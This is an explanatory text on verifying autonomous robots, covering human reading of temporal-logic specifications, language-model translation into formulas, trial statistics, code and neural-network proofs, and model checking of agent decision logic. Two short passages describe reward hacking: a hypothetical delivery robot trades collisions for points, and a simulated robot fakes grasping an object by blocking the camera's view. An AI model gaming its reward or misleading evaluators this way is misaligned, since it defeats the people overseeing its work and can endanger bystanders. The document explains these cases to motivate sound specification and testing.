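Engineers sometimes show people the specification itself instead of examples. Researchers often call temporal logic "interpretable", meaning that people can read a formula and understand what the robot will do. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory found 25 papers that made this claim, none of which had tested it on anyone but their own authors. The three researchers then ran their own test.

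The researchers recruited 62 adults, mostly from a pool of public volunteers, and also invited formal methods research groups. In a game of capture the flag on a grid, the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Each participant judged 30 specifications written in signal temporal logic, choosing whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, no plan could satisfy it, or some plans that satisfied it would lose. Participants received training and practice questions beforehand, and extra pay for correct answers.

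Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, compared with about 33% for random guessing among three answers. They tended to approve specifications, and were right more than half the time when a specification was valid but less than half the time when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and his colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan. Wrongly approving a specification is the more dangerous error for a robot, because the approved specification permits an accident.

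The participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The 13 who were familiar with formal methods were very confident in both cases. Familiarity correlated modestly with higher scores (0.28).

The researchers presented specifications as raw formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty. People also had to imagine every behaviour that the rules allowed, which is hard in any notation.

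The experiment does not give an error rate for real robot reviews. Capture the flag was new to everyone, whereas a hospital engineer would know the corridors and how the robot usually behaves. Participants who approved a bad specification lost only a small payment. But the specifications had at most 49 symbols, and Siu and colleagues consider them simple compared with the rules that most mobile robots need. The group of 13 is also too small to show how accurate experts are, and its members may have had little practice at this kind of checking. The result is a good reason not to assume that people can validate a specification by reading it, but it shows little about how well a trained specialist could do on a familiar robot.

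### Common mistakes with temporal logic

An earlier study looked at which mistakes people make. It began when two of its authors attended a talk on robot planning and noticed an error in the speaker's introduction to linear temporal logic, which neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience spotted. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) then ran four rounds of tests over two years, with 90, 57 and 11 students from successive runs of a logic course and 29 researchers who already knew the logic. The last three rounds gave these error rates:

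| Task | Students, second round | Researchers, third round | Students, fourth round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translate English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Translate a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them, and mistakes in writing do the most damage because a verification tool will check whatever formula it receives. The most common writing mistake was leaving out "always" (□). Without it, the hospital robot's requirement "person detected ⇒ stopped" applies only to the first moment of the run. A robot that started in an empty corridor would satisfy it even if it never stopped for anyone it detected later.

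People also misread "until". In linear temporal logic, "the robot waits until the nurse comes" requires the nurse to come eventually, so a robot that waits for a nurse who never comes violates its specification. Half of the students in the second round missed this requirement when they translated formulas into English. Some participants added "always" and wrote "(always red) until not red" for a light that stays on until it goes off. That formula can hold only if the light is off at the start, because a light that is always on never goes off.

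### Training and tools

The Lincoln Laboratory group tried to improve people's judgements by making them work through examples. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) gave 55 adults ten specifications each for a similar game. One group approved or rejected each specification without having to draw any routes. A second had to draw three winning routes before approving a specification, or one losing route before rejecting it. A third did the same, but the computer also checked that each route obeyed the specification.

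The groups' scores of 62%, 66% and 67% did not differ significantly, but drawing routes roughly doubled the time people took. The overall average was 65%, compared with 45% earlier, but guessing would have scored 50% this time because there were only two possible answers. One session may have been too short for the exercise to help.

One participant's good strategy was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. A model checker works the same way. Hurley and colleagues suggest that computers could show reviewers edge cases automatically, such as runs that satisfy a signal temporal logic formula by only a small margin.

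Another approach is to train people on their particular misunderstandings. In *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) built an online tutor that offers wrong answers based on known misconceptions. When a learner chooses one, the tutor shows an example of why it is wrong and then asks more questions about the same misconception. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them incorrectly. The paper does not report whether users improved.

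People got better results with a tool that does not require them to work with formulas. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues had a language model produce several candidate formulas from an English description. Their tool, PICK, then shows the user pairs of behaviours that distinguish the candidates, and the user accepts or rejects each behaviour. PICK discards a candidate only after two votes against it, so one mistaken vote does not eliminate the right formula. In their experiments, novices using PICK did as well on linear temporal logic as people trained in it.

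The effort was moderate. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people with almost no knowledge of the logic needed a median of 8 judgements to choose among 3 candidates and 13 to choose among 9. Trained people often make mistakes, so matching them is a modest standard. PICK also cannot supply a requirement that nobody thought of, such as the one about exits.

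### Rewards and demonstrations

Developers train many robots with rewards, which are numerical scores for behaviour, or with demonstrations to imitate, rather than giving them a formula. Rewards and demonstrations also specify a goal, and they can also be wrong.

Suppose the hospital robot earns 10 points for each delivery and loses 100 for each collision. If it keeps to the corridors, it makes 20 deliveries per shift without a collision and earns 200 points. If it cuts through a crowded waiting room, it makes 32 deliveries with one collision and earns 220. Training will favour the waiting room. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not want. A collision penalty of 130 points would reverse the preference, but only until a busier shift made the shortcut score higher again. The formula □¬collision rules out every collision, no matter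 how many deliveries the shortcut adds.

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots from human feedback. People watched pairs of video clips and chose the one that looked closer to the goal, and a program learned a reward from their choices. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. The learned reward reflected what the evaluators could see from one angle, and more feedback from that angle might have strengthened the mistake. Because the robot was simulated, a formula about the actual positions of the gripper and the object could have exposed the failure.

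Demonstrations leave a different gap, since they show what to do but seldom what to avoid. If people step aside in every recording of a hospital delivery, the recordings fit both "wait for people to move" and "drive at people, because they will move", and the robot may learn either rule. Manganaris and colleagues list overfitting, in which a system learns accidental features of its training examples, among the main risks of learning from demonstrations.

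Some programs infer a temporal-logic formula from examples. Reviewers can read the formula but may still be unable to tell whether it states the intended requirement. For example, Siu and colleagues quote a learned formula, part of which tests whether a quantity z stays below 1.69 between times 470 and 491.

### Spoken instructions

People would often rather tell a robot what to do in ordinary language than write a formula. A language model can translate the instruction into a formula that planning and verification tools can use. The formula must be well formed, meaning that it follows the grammar of the logic, and it must express what the person intended. The usual test of whether it does is to check that it is equivalent to a correct formula. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) defines two formulas as equivalent if exactly the same behaviours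 satisfy both.

In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on translating sentences from textbooks and from Greenman and colleagues' study into formulas. About half of the formulas were well formed, but only 24% were equivalent to the intended one. Models did much better when they had to build the formula as Python code, and the best model then passed 61%. The most common serious error was applying "always" or "eventually" to the wrong part of the sentence. The researchers checked each formula in both directions, because one that is too strong may reject a good robot, which somebody will probably notice, while one that is too weak may approve a bad robot.

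These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested six models, most of them newer, on 15 requirements from real software documents. Each model made five attempts at each requirement, and Newcomb and Ochoa judged the 450 formulas by hand. First-attempt success ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. The two studies used different sentences and marking methods, so the newer models may not explain the whole difference. Models released since may do better.

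Only 2 formulas in this test had faulty syntax, while 32 left out part of the requirement and 23 could be true when the requirement was violated. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two special conditions. GPT 5-mini wrote, in effect, "if neither condition holds, allow the override". When one of the conditions holds, the "if" part is false, so the formula is true whether or not the system allows the override. The hospital's rule about announcing patients' names had the same problem, which its third formula fixed. Across all six models, only 17% of first attempts at the override requirement were correct.

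Automatic checks don't ensure that a formula has the intended meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a specialised translator with built-in checks. Of its formulas, 93.7% were well formed and 86.2% were also satisfiable and non-trivial, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the intended formula. At least 58% therefore passed every check and still had the wrong meaning. In *LTLGuard* (2026), tools that enforce grammar, combined with relevant examples, raised the share of well-formed formulas from Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 10% to 93%, while the share with the right meaning rose from 7% to about 40%.

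A robot's formula must also refer to the right things in its surroundings. The instruction "take this to Mr Khan's ward" could produce a formula that has the right logical structure but names the wrong ward. *GinSign* (2025) reports that an existing translator, Lang2LTL, got the logical structure right every time in three test settings. When each term also had to refer to the right object or place, its accuracy fell to 74% for traffic lights, 59% for search and rescue and 39% for a warehouse. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) found the same weakness in three other systems, whose overall accuracy ranged from 26% to 60%.

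Researchers can measure these error rates because they already have the correct formula, but a hospital porter giving an instruction doesn't, so the robot has to check the meaning with the porter. Asking a model for several formulas helps, since each of Newcomb and Ochoa's models produced at least one correct formula in five attempts for 13 or 14 of the 15 requirements. A tool like PICK could then show the porter a few behaviours on which the formulas differ. When none of the formulas is correct, the porter should end up rejecting them all, and the robot should ask for the instruction again instead of acting on the least bad one.

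## Measuring what the components can do

The hospital's specification now requires the detector to report *person ahead* within 0.2 seconds, with probability at least 0.99, whenever somebody comes within 2 metres. The supplier replies that the detector works. To check that, somebody has to restate "works" as a claim with stated conditions, a definition of one trial and an error rate.

### From "it works" to a testable claim

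The claim might be that in level corridors, with the lights on and nobody walking faster than 1 metre per second, the detector misses fewer than 1% of encounters. An encounter starts when a person comes within 2 metres and ends when they move out of range. The detector misses the encounter if *person ahead* is still false after 0.2 seconds, or if it becomes false again before the encounter ends. Testers should fix these rules before they start, so that they don't have to decide afterwards whether a late detection counts.

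Developers more often report accuracy per image, which can hide the errors that matter. If only 5% of the camera's images contain a person, a detector that never reports anybody is right 95% of the time. Counting only the images that contain a person helps, but it still doesn't show whether the misses are concentrated on certain people. Suppose the detector misses 1% of those images, and the camera takes two images before the 0.2-second deadline. If the misses are scattered at random, the detector misses both images in about one encounter in 10,000. If it instead misses every image of the 1% of patients who use wheelchairs, its accuracy per image is the same, but it misses both images in one encounter in 100.

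False alarms need a separate measure, such as unnecessary stops per hour. Otherwise the supplier could meet the 1% claim with a detector that always reports a person, which would prevent the robot from making any deliveries.

A test can record successes that the robot did not cause. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) describes a simulated test in which 5 of 200 scenes registered as successes after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot had done anything meaningful, so a robot that stood still would have scored 2.5%. The researchers dropped those five scenes and watched the recording of every remaining success.

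The conditions include whether the trials took place in simulation. In the 2026 workshop report, Farrell and colleagues describe a robot for grasping space debris that appeared to meet its requirements in simulation, but tests on a physical rig exposed hardware limitations.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the supplier stages n encounters and the detector misses none. The true miss rate need not be zero, but a high one would make such a clean record unlikely. If the detector misses each encounter with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no misses in n encounters is:

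(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Encounters without a miss | Upper limit on the miss rate | 3/n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

Showing with 95% confidence that the detector meets the hospital's 1% limit on misses therefore takes 299 encounters without a miss. The 95% means that a detector with a true miss rate of 1% or more has less than a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that this particular detector meets the limit.

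*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, uses a stricter two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one. For 20 successes in 20 trials, this gives a lower limit of 83.2% on the success rate, so the failure rate could be as high as 16.8% rather than 13.9%.

If the supplier wants to allow for one miss and still show a rate below 1%, it has to plan a longer test of 473 encounters from the start. This method is impractical for very rare failures. To show that it meets the requirement of fewer than one accident per million hours, a vehicle would have to drive for about three million hours, or more than 340 years, without an accident.

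### Trials that count for less than they seem

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the encounters the robot will have in use. The supplier might stage all 300 encounters in one well-lit room with three of its own engineers. If the detector can detect those people in that room, it will probably do so every time, so the later trials add almost no information. The result would also be weak evidence of how well the detector works in a corridor with a window at the end.

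Thirty trials in each of ten rooms provide less evidence than 300 independent trials, because results within a room tend to be similar. If the outcome depends entirely on the room, they amount to ten trials, and the upper limit is 26%. In practice the outcome depends only partly on the room, so the upper limit lies between 1% and 26%, and the supplier has to estimate how strongly results within a room are correlated. *Physical AI* lists shared set-ups, shared operators and continuous operation as sources of such correlation. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, applies the same reasoning to claims about unfamiliar objects, where the relevant sample size is the number of objects tried rather than the number of attempts.

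An overall miss rate can also hide poor performance on one group. If 12 of the 300 encounters involved wheelchairs, a record of no misses only bounds the miss rate for wheelchair users at 22%. The patient at the fire exit used a wheelchair, so the hospital should ask for a separate test with wheelchair users.

Testers can also bias the result by choosing when to stop. Suppose the supplier finds an excuse after each miss, such as a smudged lens, and starts the count again. A detector that misses 1% of encounters has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 without a miss. Over ten separate runs of 300, it has a 40% chance of at least one clean run, which the supplier could truthfully show the hospital. If the supplier repairs something after a miss, it has a new detector and must start a new count, but the hospital should still see the old count.

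Selecting which results to report can inflate success rates even when no one intends to deceive. Developers save several versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and often report the best. *SuperSuit* (2026), which describes a system for collecting robot demonstrations, tested three checkpoints 20 times per task and reported the best one for each condition. *SuperSuit* acknowledges that this raises the reported success rates. Choosing a checkpoint first and then testing it on new trials would have removed the bias.

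Stopping early is legitimate if the statistical method allows for it. In a sequential test, the testers check results as they come in, but they set the stopping rule in advance, and it accounts for the repeated checks. *Physical AI* cites a sequential test that compares two robot policies in 10 to 50 trials and needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods.

### When failures are common

A robot arm that unpacks medicines will drop things far more often than once in a hundred attempts, so a zero-failure test is no use. Testers instead report a success rate with an interval around it. Many robotics researchers use the Wilson interval. For a success rate p̂ in n trials, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are:

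(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Nine successes in ten trials give a confidence interval for the success rate of 60% to 98%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the interval for every possible result out of ten, and even ten successes give a lower bound of only 72%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, also uses ten trials per task. It treats the result for any single task as a coarse indication and recommends at least 100 trials for firmer conclusions. With 100 trials, the interval extends about 10 percentage points either side when the success rate is near 50%.

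*Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) gives both the counts and the intervals for a real robot. The researchers compared NISE, their method for controlling an arm, with three others on five laboratory tasks. Each method had 30 attempts at each task, and a person reset the scene and varied the objects' positions between attempts. A gear assembly counted as a success only if the gear sat stably after the arm let go.

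| Task | NISE | Best of the other three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assemble the gear | 25/30 (66–93%) | 11/30 (22–55%) |
| Remove the lid of a Petri dish | 20/30 (49–81%) | 10/30 (19–51%) |

On the gear, the intervals are far apart, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. On the lid, they overlap slightly, but a direct test of 20 against 10 successes still finds a significant difference. Neither result is close to what a hospital would accept, since NISE may fail with the gear as often as one time in three.

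Thirty attempts were enough here because the differences were large. *Physical AI* calculates that testers need about 356 independent trials of each policy to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one. That many trials gives them an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. Many comparisons use far fewer. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* discusses an example with 20 trials per policy, where one policy scored 18 percentage points higher but still had more than a one in ten chance of being worse. It also quotes a warning from Kress-Gazit and colleagues that many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

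Testers need fewer trials if they record how far the arm got instead of only whether it finished, because each trial gives more information. The same survey cites a case in which a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish needed only 18 with graded scores. However, the hospital cares whether the medicine reached the shelf, so graded scores are more useful for choosing between two arms than for making a final claim about one.

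What an interval covers also depends on what counts as a trial. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, each of the ten trials was a complete training run, so the interval includes the variation between training runs. *SuperSuit* trained each policy once, so its intervals apply only to the models it tested. If the hospital's supplier retrains its detector for a software update, the 299 encounters are evidence about the old detector, not the new one.

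### Proving that code cannot crash

Some faults almost never show up in trials, such as a division by zero that occurs only with an unusual combination of sensor readings. For ordinary program code, engineers can sometimes prove that such faults are impossible.

In *Verification and testing of mobile robot navigation algorithms*, Trojanek and Eder (2014) studied software that steers a robot towards a goal and around obstacles. They translated the algorithms of three well-known open-source programs, VFH+, ND and SND, by hand from C and C++ into SPARK, a programming language designed for reliable software. They wanted to rule out errors that make a program crash or behave unpredictably: reading outside an array, dividing by zero, numerical overflow, taking the square root of a negative number, using a variable before it has a value, and several memory errors.

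The tool GNATprove generates a verification condition for each operation in a program that could fail. For a division, the condition is that the divisor is never zero. If a function divides by one of its inputs, the programmer states in the function's contract that the input must not be zero, and GNATprove checks whether every call meets this requirement. Automatic solvers try to prove each condition for all possible values, which are too many to test.

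Before attempting the proofs, Trojanek and Eder ran the translated programs in a simulator with automatic error checks switched on.

| Program | Errors found in simulation | Conditions proved automatically |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VFH+ | Read array element −1 at every start; called mathematical functions on invalid values | 701 of 748 |
| ND | None | 483 of 540 |
| SND | Calculation gave "not a number" whenever the robot reached its goal | 366 of 375 |

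Users had run the original programs for years without noticing these errors. In C, reading element −1 of an array usually returns whatever is next to it in memory, and the other errors did not affect the final steering commands.

Trojanek and Eder completed the argument only for SND. They examined its nine remaining conditions by hand, using pen and paper to check three that involved trigonometry. In two others, they found assumptions about the program's settings that its original authors had never written down. For VFH+ and ND, dozens of conditions remained unproved. In the talk *Gaining Confidence in the Correctness of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, Eder later said the work had shown that the corrected code was safe from run-time errors other than floating-point ones, a broader claim than the paper supports.

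Computers store most measurements as floating-point numbers, which have limited size and precision. The solvers could not handle these numbers in reasonable time, so Trojanek and Eder assumed that floating-point arithmetic was exact and never overflowed. They acknowledge that overflow could still occur.

The proof also did not cover the roughly 2,000 lines of C++ that connect the algorithms to the robot, and the researchers did not prove that their translation behaved like the original. Most importantly, the proof did not address whether the robot avoids obstacles. If a program never divided by zero, it could satisfy all 375 conditions and still steer the robot at the patient in the wheelchair.

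### Cheaper proofs

Such proofs have been rare because translating and annotating code by hand is slow. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a joint project with the company Theorem. Claude worked on compiled code, so nobody had to rewrite the libraries in a special language. The proofs came to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

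Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs to find crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how the team turned existing fuzz tests into statements to prove. Each proof had to show that the test program finishes normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and a separate program, Rocq, checked them. The work took a few weeks, and Claude also patched bugs it found.

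Nobody has to trust the language model's reasoning, because the proof checker rejects every invalid proof. Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that this makes proofs a particularly good use for language models, since the model can try again after a rejection. A second project, *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), supports the view that scale is no longer the main obstacle. AI agents copied 4,071 functions of the standard Python interpreter into the proof language Lean, tested each copy against real Python, and then proved properties of the copies. The project produced 418 bug reports.

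These results are good evidence that the cost is falling, but they do not transfer directly to a robot. The 123 libraries are the successes, and Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs it could not prove correct. The proofs treat each program as running alone in a single thread, on a mathematical model of one type of processor. A robot usually runs many programs at once, and they can interfere with each other.

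A verified program also depends on unverified software underneath it. In *who watches the watchers*, a programmer fuzzed a verified implementation of the compression library zlib. Over more than 105 million runs, the fuzzers found a memory error in Lean's runtime system, which the program needs to run.

The properties in these projects were also easy to state, since no program should crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as cases where software conflicts with the implicit rules for how it should work. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect. A navigation program that confuses left and right has a logic bug, and to rule it out somebody has to specify which way the robot should turn. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) work for a company that sells verification, but in *The proof is in the spec* they see specification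 as the bottleneck, as Rozier did ten years earlier.

### Proofs about neural networks

A code proof can show that the program running a neural network never crashes, but not that the network's answers are right, because those depend on millions of numbers set by training. Researchers usually prove a weaker property called local robustness, because there is no formula to check the answers against. Local robustness means that small changes to a particular image do not change the network's answer.

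In symbols, a network f is locally robust at an image x, with radius ε, if for every image x′:

(|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i) ⇒ f(x′) = f(x)

A camera with two pixels is enough to show how a proof works. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the image is x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.35. The network computes:

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = a − b

The network reports a person if the score is above 0. For this image, a is 0.95 and b is 0.25, so the score is 0.7 and the network reports a person.

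If each pixel can vary by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.25 and 0.45. Adding the lower bounds and then the upper bounds shows that a lies between 0.75 and 1.15. Similarly, b lies between 0.05 and 0.45. The score is therefore at least 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.3. Since this is above 0, the network is proven robust for all the infinitely many images in that range.

With ε = 0.2, the same method gives a ≥ 0.55 and b ≤ 0.65, which guarantees only that the score is at least −0.1. The network may still be robust, because this bound combines the smallest a, which needs x₁ = 0.4, with the largest b, which needs x₁ = 0.8, and no image has both. Splitting the range of x₁ in two proves that the network is robust. If x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6, then b is at most 0.45 and the score is at least 0.1. If x₁ is between 0.6 and 0.8, then a is at least 0.75 and the score is again at least 0.1.

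The best tools calculate tighter bounds than these and split where it helps most, but a real network may still need an enormous number of splits.

### What the verification tools can manage

Researchers compare the tools every year in the VNN-COMP competition. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool must either prove the property or find a counterexample. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came a close second with 3,108. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that a language model wrote the code.

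Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and Agate, an unfinished newcomer, had 955. A robot maker who relies on a proof about a neural network should therefore ask which tool produced it, and preferably run a second tool as well. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check, as Rocq checks proofs about code.

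Guaranteeing that a network is robust means giving up some accuracy. One set of problems uses networks trained specifically to be robust, on small photographs of ten kinds of object. One network classified 83.5% of the test photographs correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove only 66.0% to be both correct and robust when every colour value could change by up to 2 levels out of 255. For changes of up to 8 levels, a network of the same design was correct on 57.2% and provably robust on 35.5%. Across six such networks, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5% of the problems within 1,000 seconds each.

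The benchmark problems closer to robotics are still small. One, for object detection, uses a cut-down version of the YOLO detector on images of 52 by 52 pixels. In another, MetaRoom, the task is to determine whether a network still recognises an object when a robot's camera moves slightly indoors. The movement is typically a hundredth of a millimetre, which the hospital robot covers in a hundred-thousandth of a second.

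### Robustness is not recognition

A network that labels every image "person" is perfectly robust, because no change to the image changes the label. A network that misclassifies the patient in the wheelchair as furniture may also be robust at that image, and the proof then shows that it makes the same mistake on every similar image. Counting only photographs that the network classifies correctly removes this problem for the test photographs, but not for any others.

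A test that allows only small changes in brightness also leaves out most of what happens in a corridor. If a patient in a dark coat moves sideways by one pixel in front of a white wall, the pixels at the edge of the coat may change by 200 levels, a hundred times the limit in the 2-level test. Raising ε to cover such movements does not work, because once ε reaches half the brightness range, the allowed changes can turn every image the same uniform grey, and a good detector should not report a person in a grey image.

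Some researchers replace brightness changes with more realistic ones. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a second network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verification tool must prove that the classifier recognises all of them. The proof's relevance depends on which images the second network can generate.

Correct behavior is easier to specify for networks with a few meaningful inputs. The competition still includes ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs describing the positions and movements of the aircraft, so engineers can state what the network should advise over a whole range of situations.

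### Choosing between trials and proofs

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials | The failure rate is probably below a stated limit | Independent trials that resemble real use, and correct labels |
| Code proof | Certain errors cannot occur for any input in the stated range | The models of the processor and of the arithmetic, and the software underneath |
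| Network proof | Small changes to particular images do not alter the answer | Correct answers for the original images, a realistic range of changes and a reliable tool |

The hospital's requirement is about how often the detector misses people, so only trials can show whether the detector meets it. A proof about the code or the network doesn't give a miss rate. If the supplier can afford only one kind of evidence for the detector, it should stage encounters with people, including many in wheelchairs.

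Proofs are worth the extra effort where trials are likely to miss errors. Three hundred encounters will probably not include the one laser reading in a million that crashes the navigation program, but a code proof covers it. A network proof can show that slight camera noise won't switch *person ahead* on or off for a particular image, an error testers would find only by luck. Trials can also miss an error that happens every time. VFH+ read the wrong piece of memory whenever it started, but its users saw the robot drive normally.

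## Proving that the decision logic chooses correctly

Even if trials have shown that the hospital robot's detector meets its 99% requirement, the robot could still drive into somebody it has detected, as the one with the swapped priorities did. To rule that out, engineers must examine the program that turns predicates into actions. If they designed the robot suitably, a computer can check every choice that program could make.

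### A separate program for the choices

In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster put the high-level choices in a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a program that selects plans based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. Separate control software steers and brakes. The agent becomes involved only when the robot needs a new decision, for example after a part fails or the destination changes.

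A BDI agent's reasons for a decision are in its plans, which people can read, whereas a neural network's reasons are hard to extract. In Gwendolen, the group's programming language, a plan consists of a trigger, a guard and a list of deeds. One of the hospital robot's plans might have the trigger "gains the belief *person ahead*", the guard "does not believe it has stopped" and the deed "command a stop". When the trigger occurs and the guard is true, the agent carries out the deeds, which can also add or delete beliefs and goals. It then takes in new perceptions and starts again.

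The group proves that the agent never chooses an action that it believes will lead to a collision. This is weaker than proving that the robot never hits anyone, because it covers the agent's choices and not their results.

### How the checker explores the program

Many model checkers work on a simplified model of a program, which somebody has to write and may get wrong. The group's checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), runs the agent program itself. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) counts it as a benefit that AJPF checks the code the agent will run in operation. AJPF does this before the robot is in operation, so it does not slow the robot down.

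AJPF extends Java PathFinder, a checker for Java programs from NASA's Ames Research Center. Gwendolen programs run on an interpreter written in Java, and Java PathFinder executes that interpreter on a virtual machine that can return to earlier points in a run. Wherever the run could continue in several ways, for example because a sensor might or might not report a person, the checker follows one branch, then goes back and follows the next. It checks the property along each branch and skips states it has already explored. The search ends when no branches are left or when the checker finds a violation, which it reports with the events that led to it.

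Engineers write the properties in linear temporal logic with four extra operators:

| Operator | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| B f | The agent believes f |
| G f | The agent has the goal f |
| A f | The agent performs the action f |
| I f | The agent intends f, so it has the goal and has selected a plan for it |

For a robot that searches collapsed buildings, Fisher, Dennis and Webster verified this property:

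□(B can leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area empty))

It means that the robot believes it can leave only if it believes that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty.

The property language cannot express deadlines, so AJPF can show that the agent will eventually command a stop but not that it will do so within 0.2 seconds. The result also depends on the interpreter and the ordinary Java virtual machine that runs it in the finished robot.

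### Two predicates, four cases

Dennis gives a very small example in a later paper of her own, also called *Verifying autonomous systems*. A robot receives two predicates, *obstacle* and *path*, and has two plans: if it believes there is an obstacle, it stops, and if it believes there is a path, it follows it. The property to verify is that if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop:

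□(B obstacle ⇒ ◇ A stop)

There are only four combinations of predicates to check.

| Obstacle | Path | "Stop" has priority | "Follow" has priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | Neither plan applies | Neither plan applies |
| Yes | No | Stops | Stops |
| No | Yes | Follows the path | Follows the path |
| Yes | Yes | Stops | Follows the path, towards the obstacle |

The two versions of the program differ only in the last case. A tester who put an obstacle on open ground and then tried the robot on a clear path would see both versions behave correctly. The model checker would find a run in which both predicates stay true and the robot with the wrong priority never stops. Dennis says the errors her group finds are typically like this one, where the programmer has not correctly specified what should happen when several events coincide.

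### Letting the inputs arrive in any order

A decision program makes choices repeatedly, so the checker must be given a description of which combinations of predicates could come next. The simplest approach, which Dennis calls an unstructured environment, lets any combination follow any other. The checker therefore includes cases where the robot keeps moving after a stop command, or where an obstacle appears instantly.

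With n predicates, there are 2ⁿ combinations at each step, and so 2ⁿᵏ possible sequences over k steps. Ten predicates give 1,024 combinations at the first step, about a million sequences after two steps and about a billion after three. The checker does not have to check each sequence separately, because many lead to the same state. If the agent remembered only the current values of its ten predicates, it would have 1,024 states, however long it ran. But every further yes-or-no fact it remembers can double that number.

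A property that holds in an unstructured environment also holds in the real one, as long as the real one supplies the same predicates. If the property fails, engineers have to check whether the counterexample could really happen. Fisher, Dennis and Webster could not prove that a satellite always believes it is on its path, because in an unstructured environment anything might push it off. They proved instead that whenever the satellite believes it has left the path, it eventually forms an intention to return. One of their failed proof attempts exposed a real bug. If the satellite received a message to move somewhere else while it was dealing with a broken fuel line, it could try to go to two places at once.

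Engineers can shorten the search by excluding combinations they consider impossible. For a cruise-control program, Dennis assumed, among other things, that a driver never brakes and accelerates at the same time. These assumptions cut the checking time from 32 minutes to 8. However, the proof does not cover a driver who presses both pedals, so the car has to be monitored for that on the road.

In Dennis's cruise-control example, the predicates change only when the agent acts, so even with an unstructured environment, the proof does not cover a change that occurs while the agent is deciding. A proof also does not cover anything for which the agent has no predicate, such as the hospital's fire exits.

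### An unmanned aircraft and the Rules of the Air

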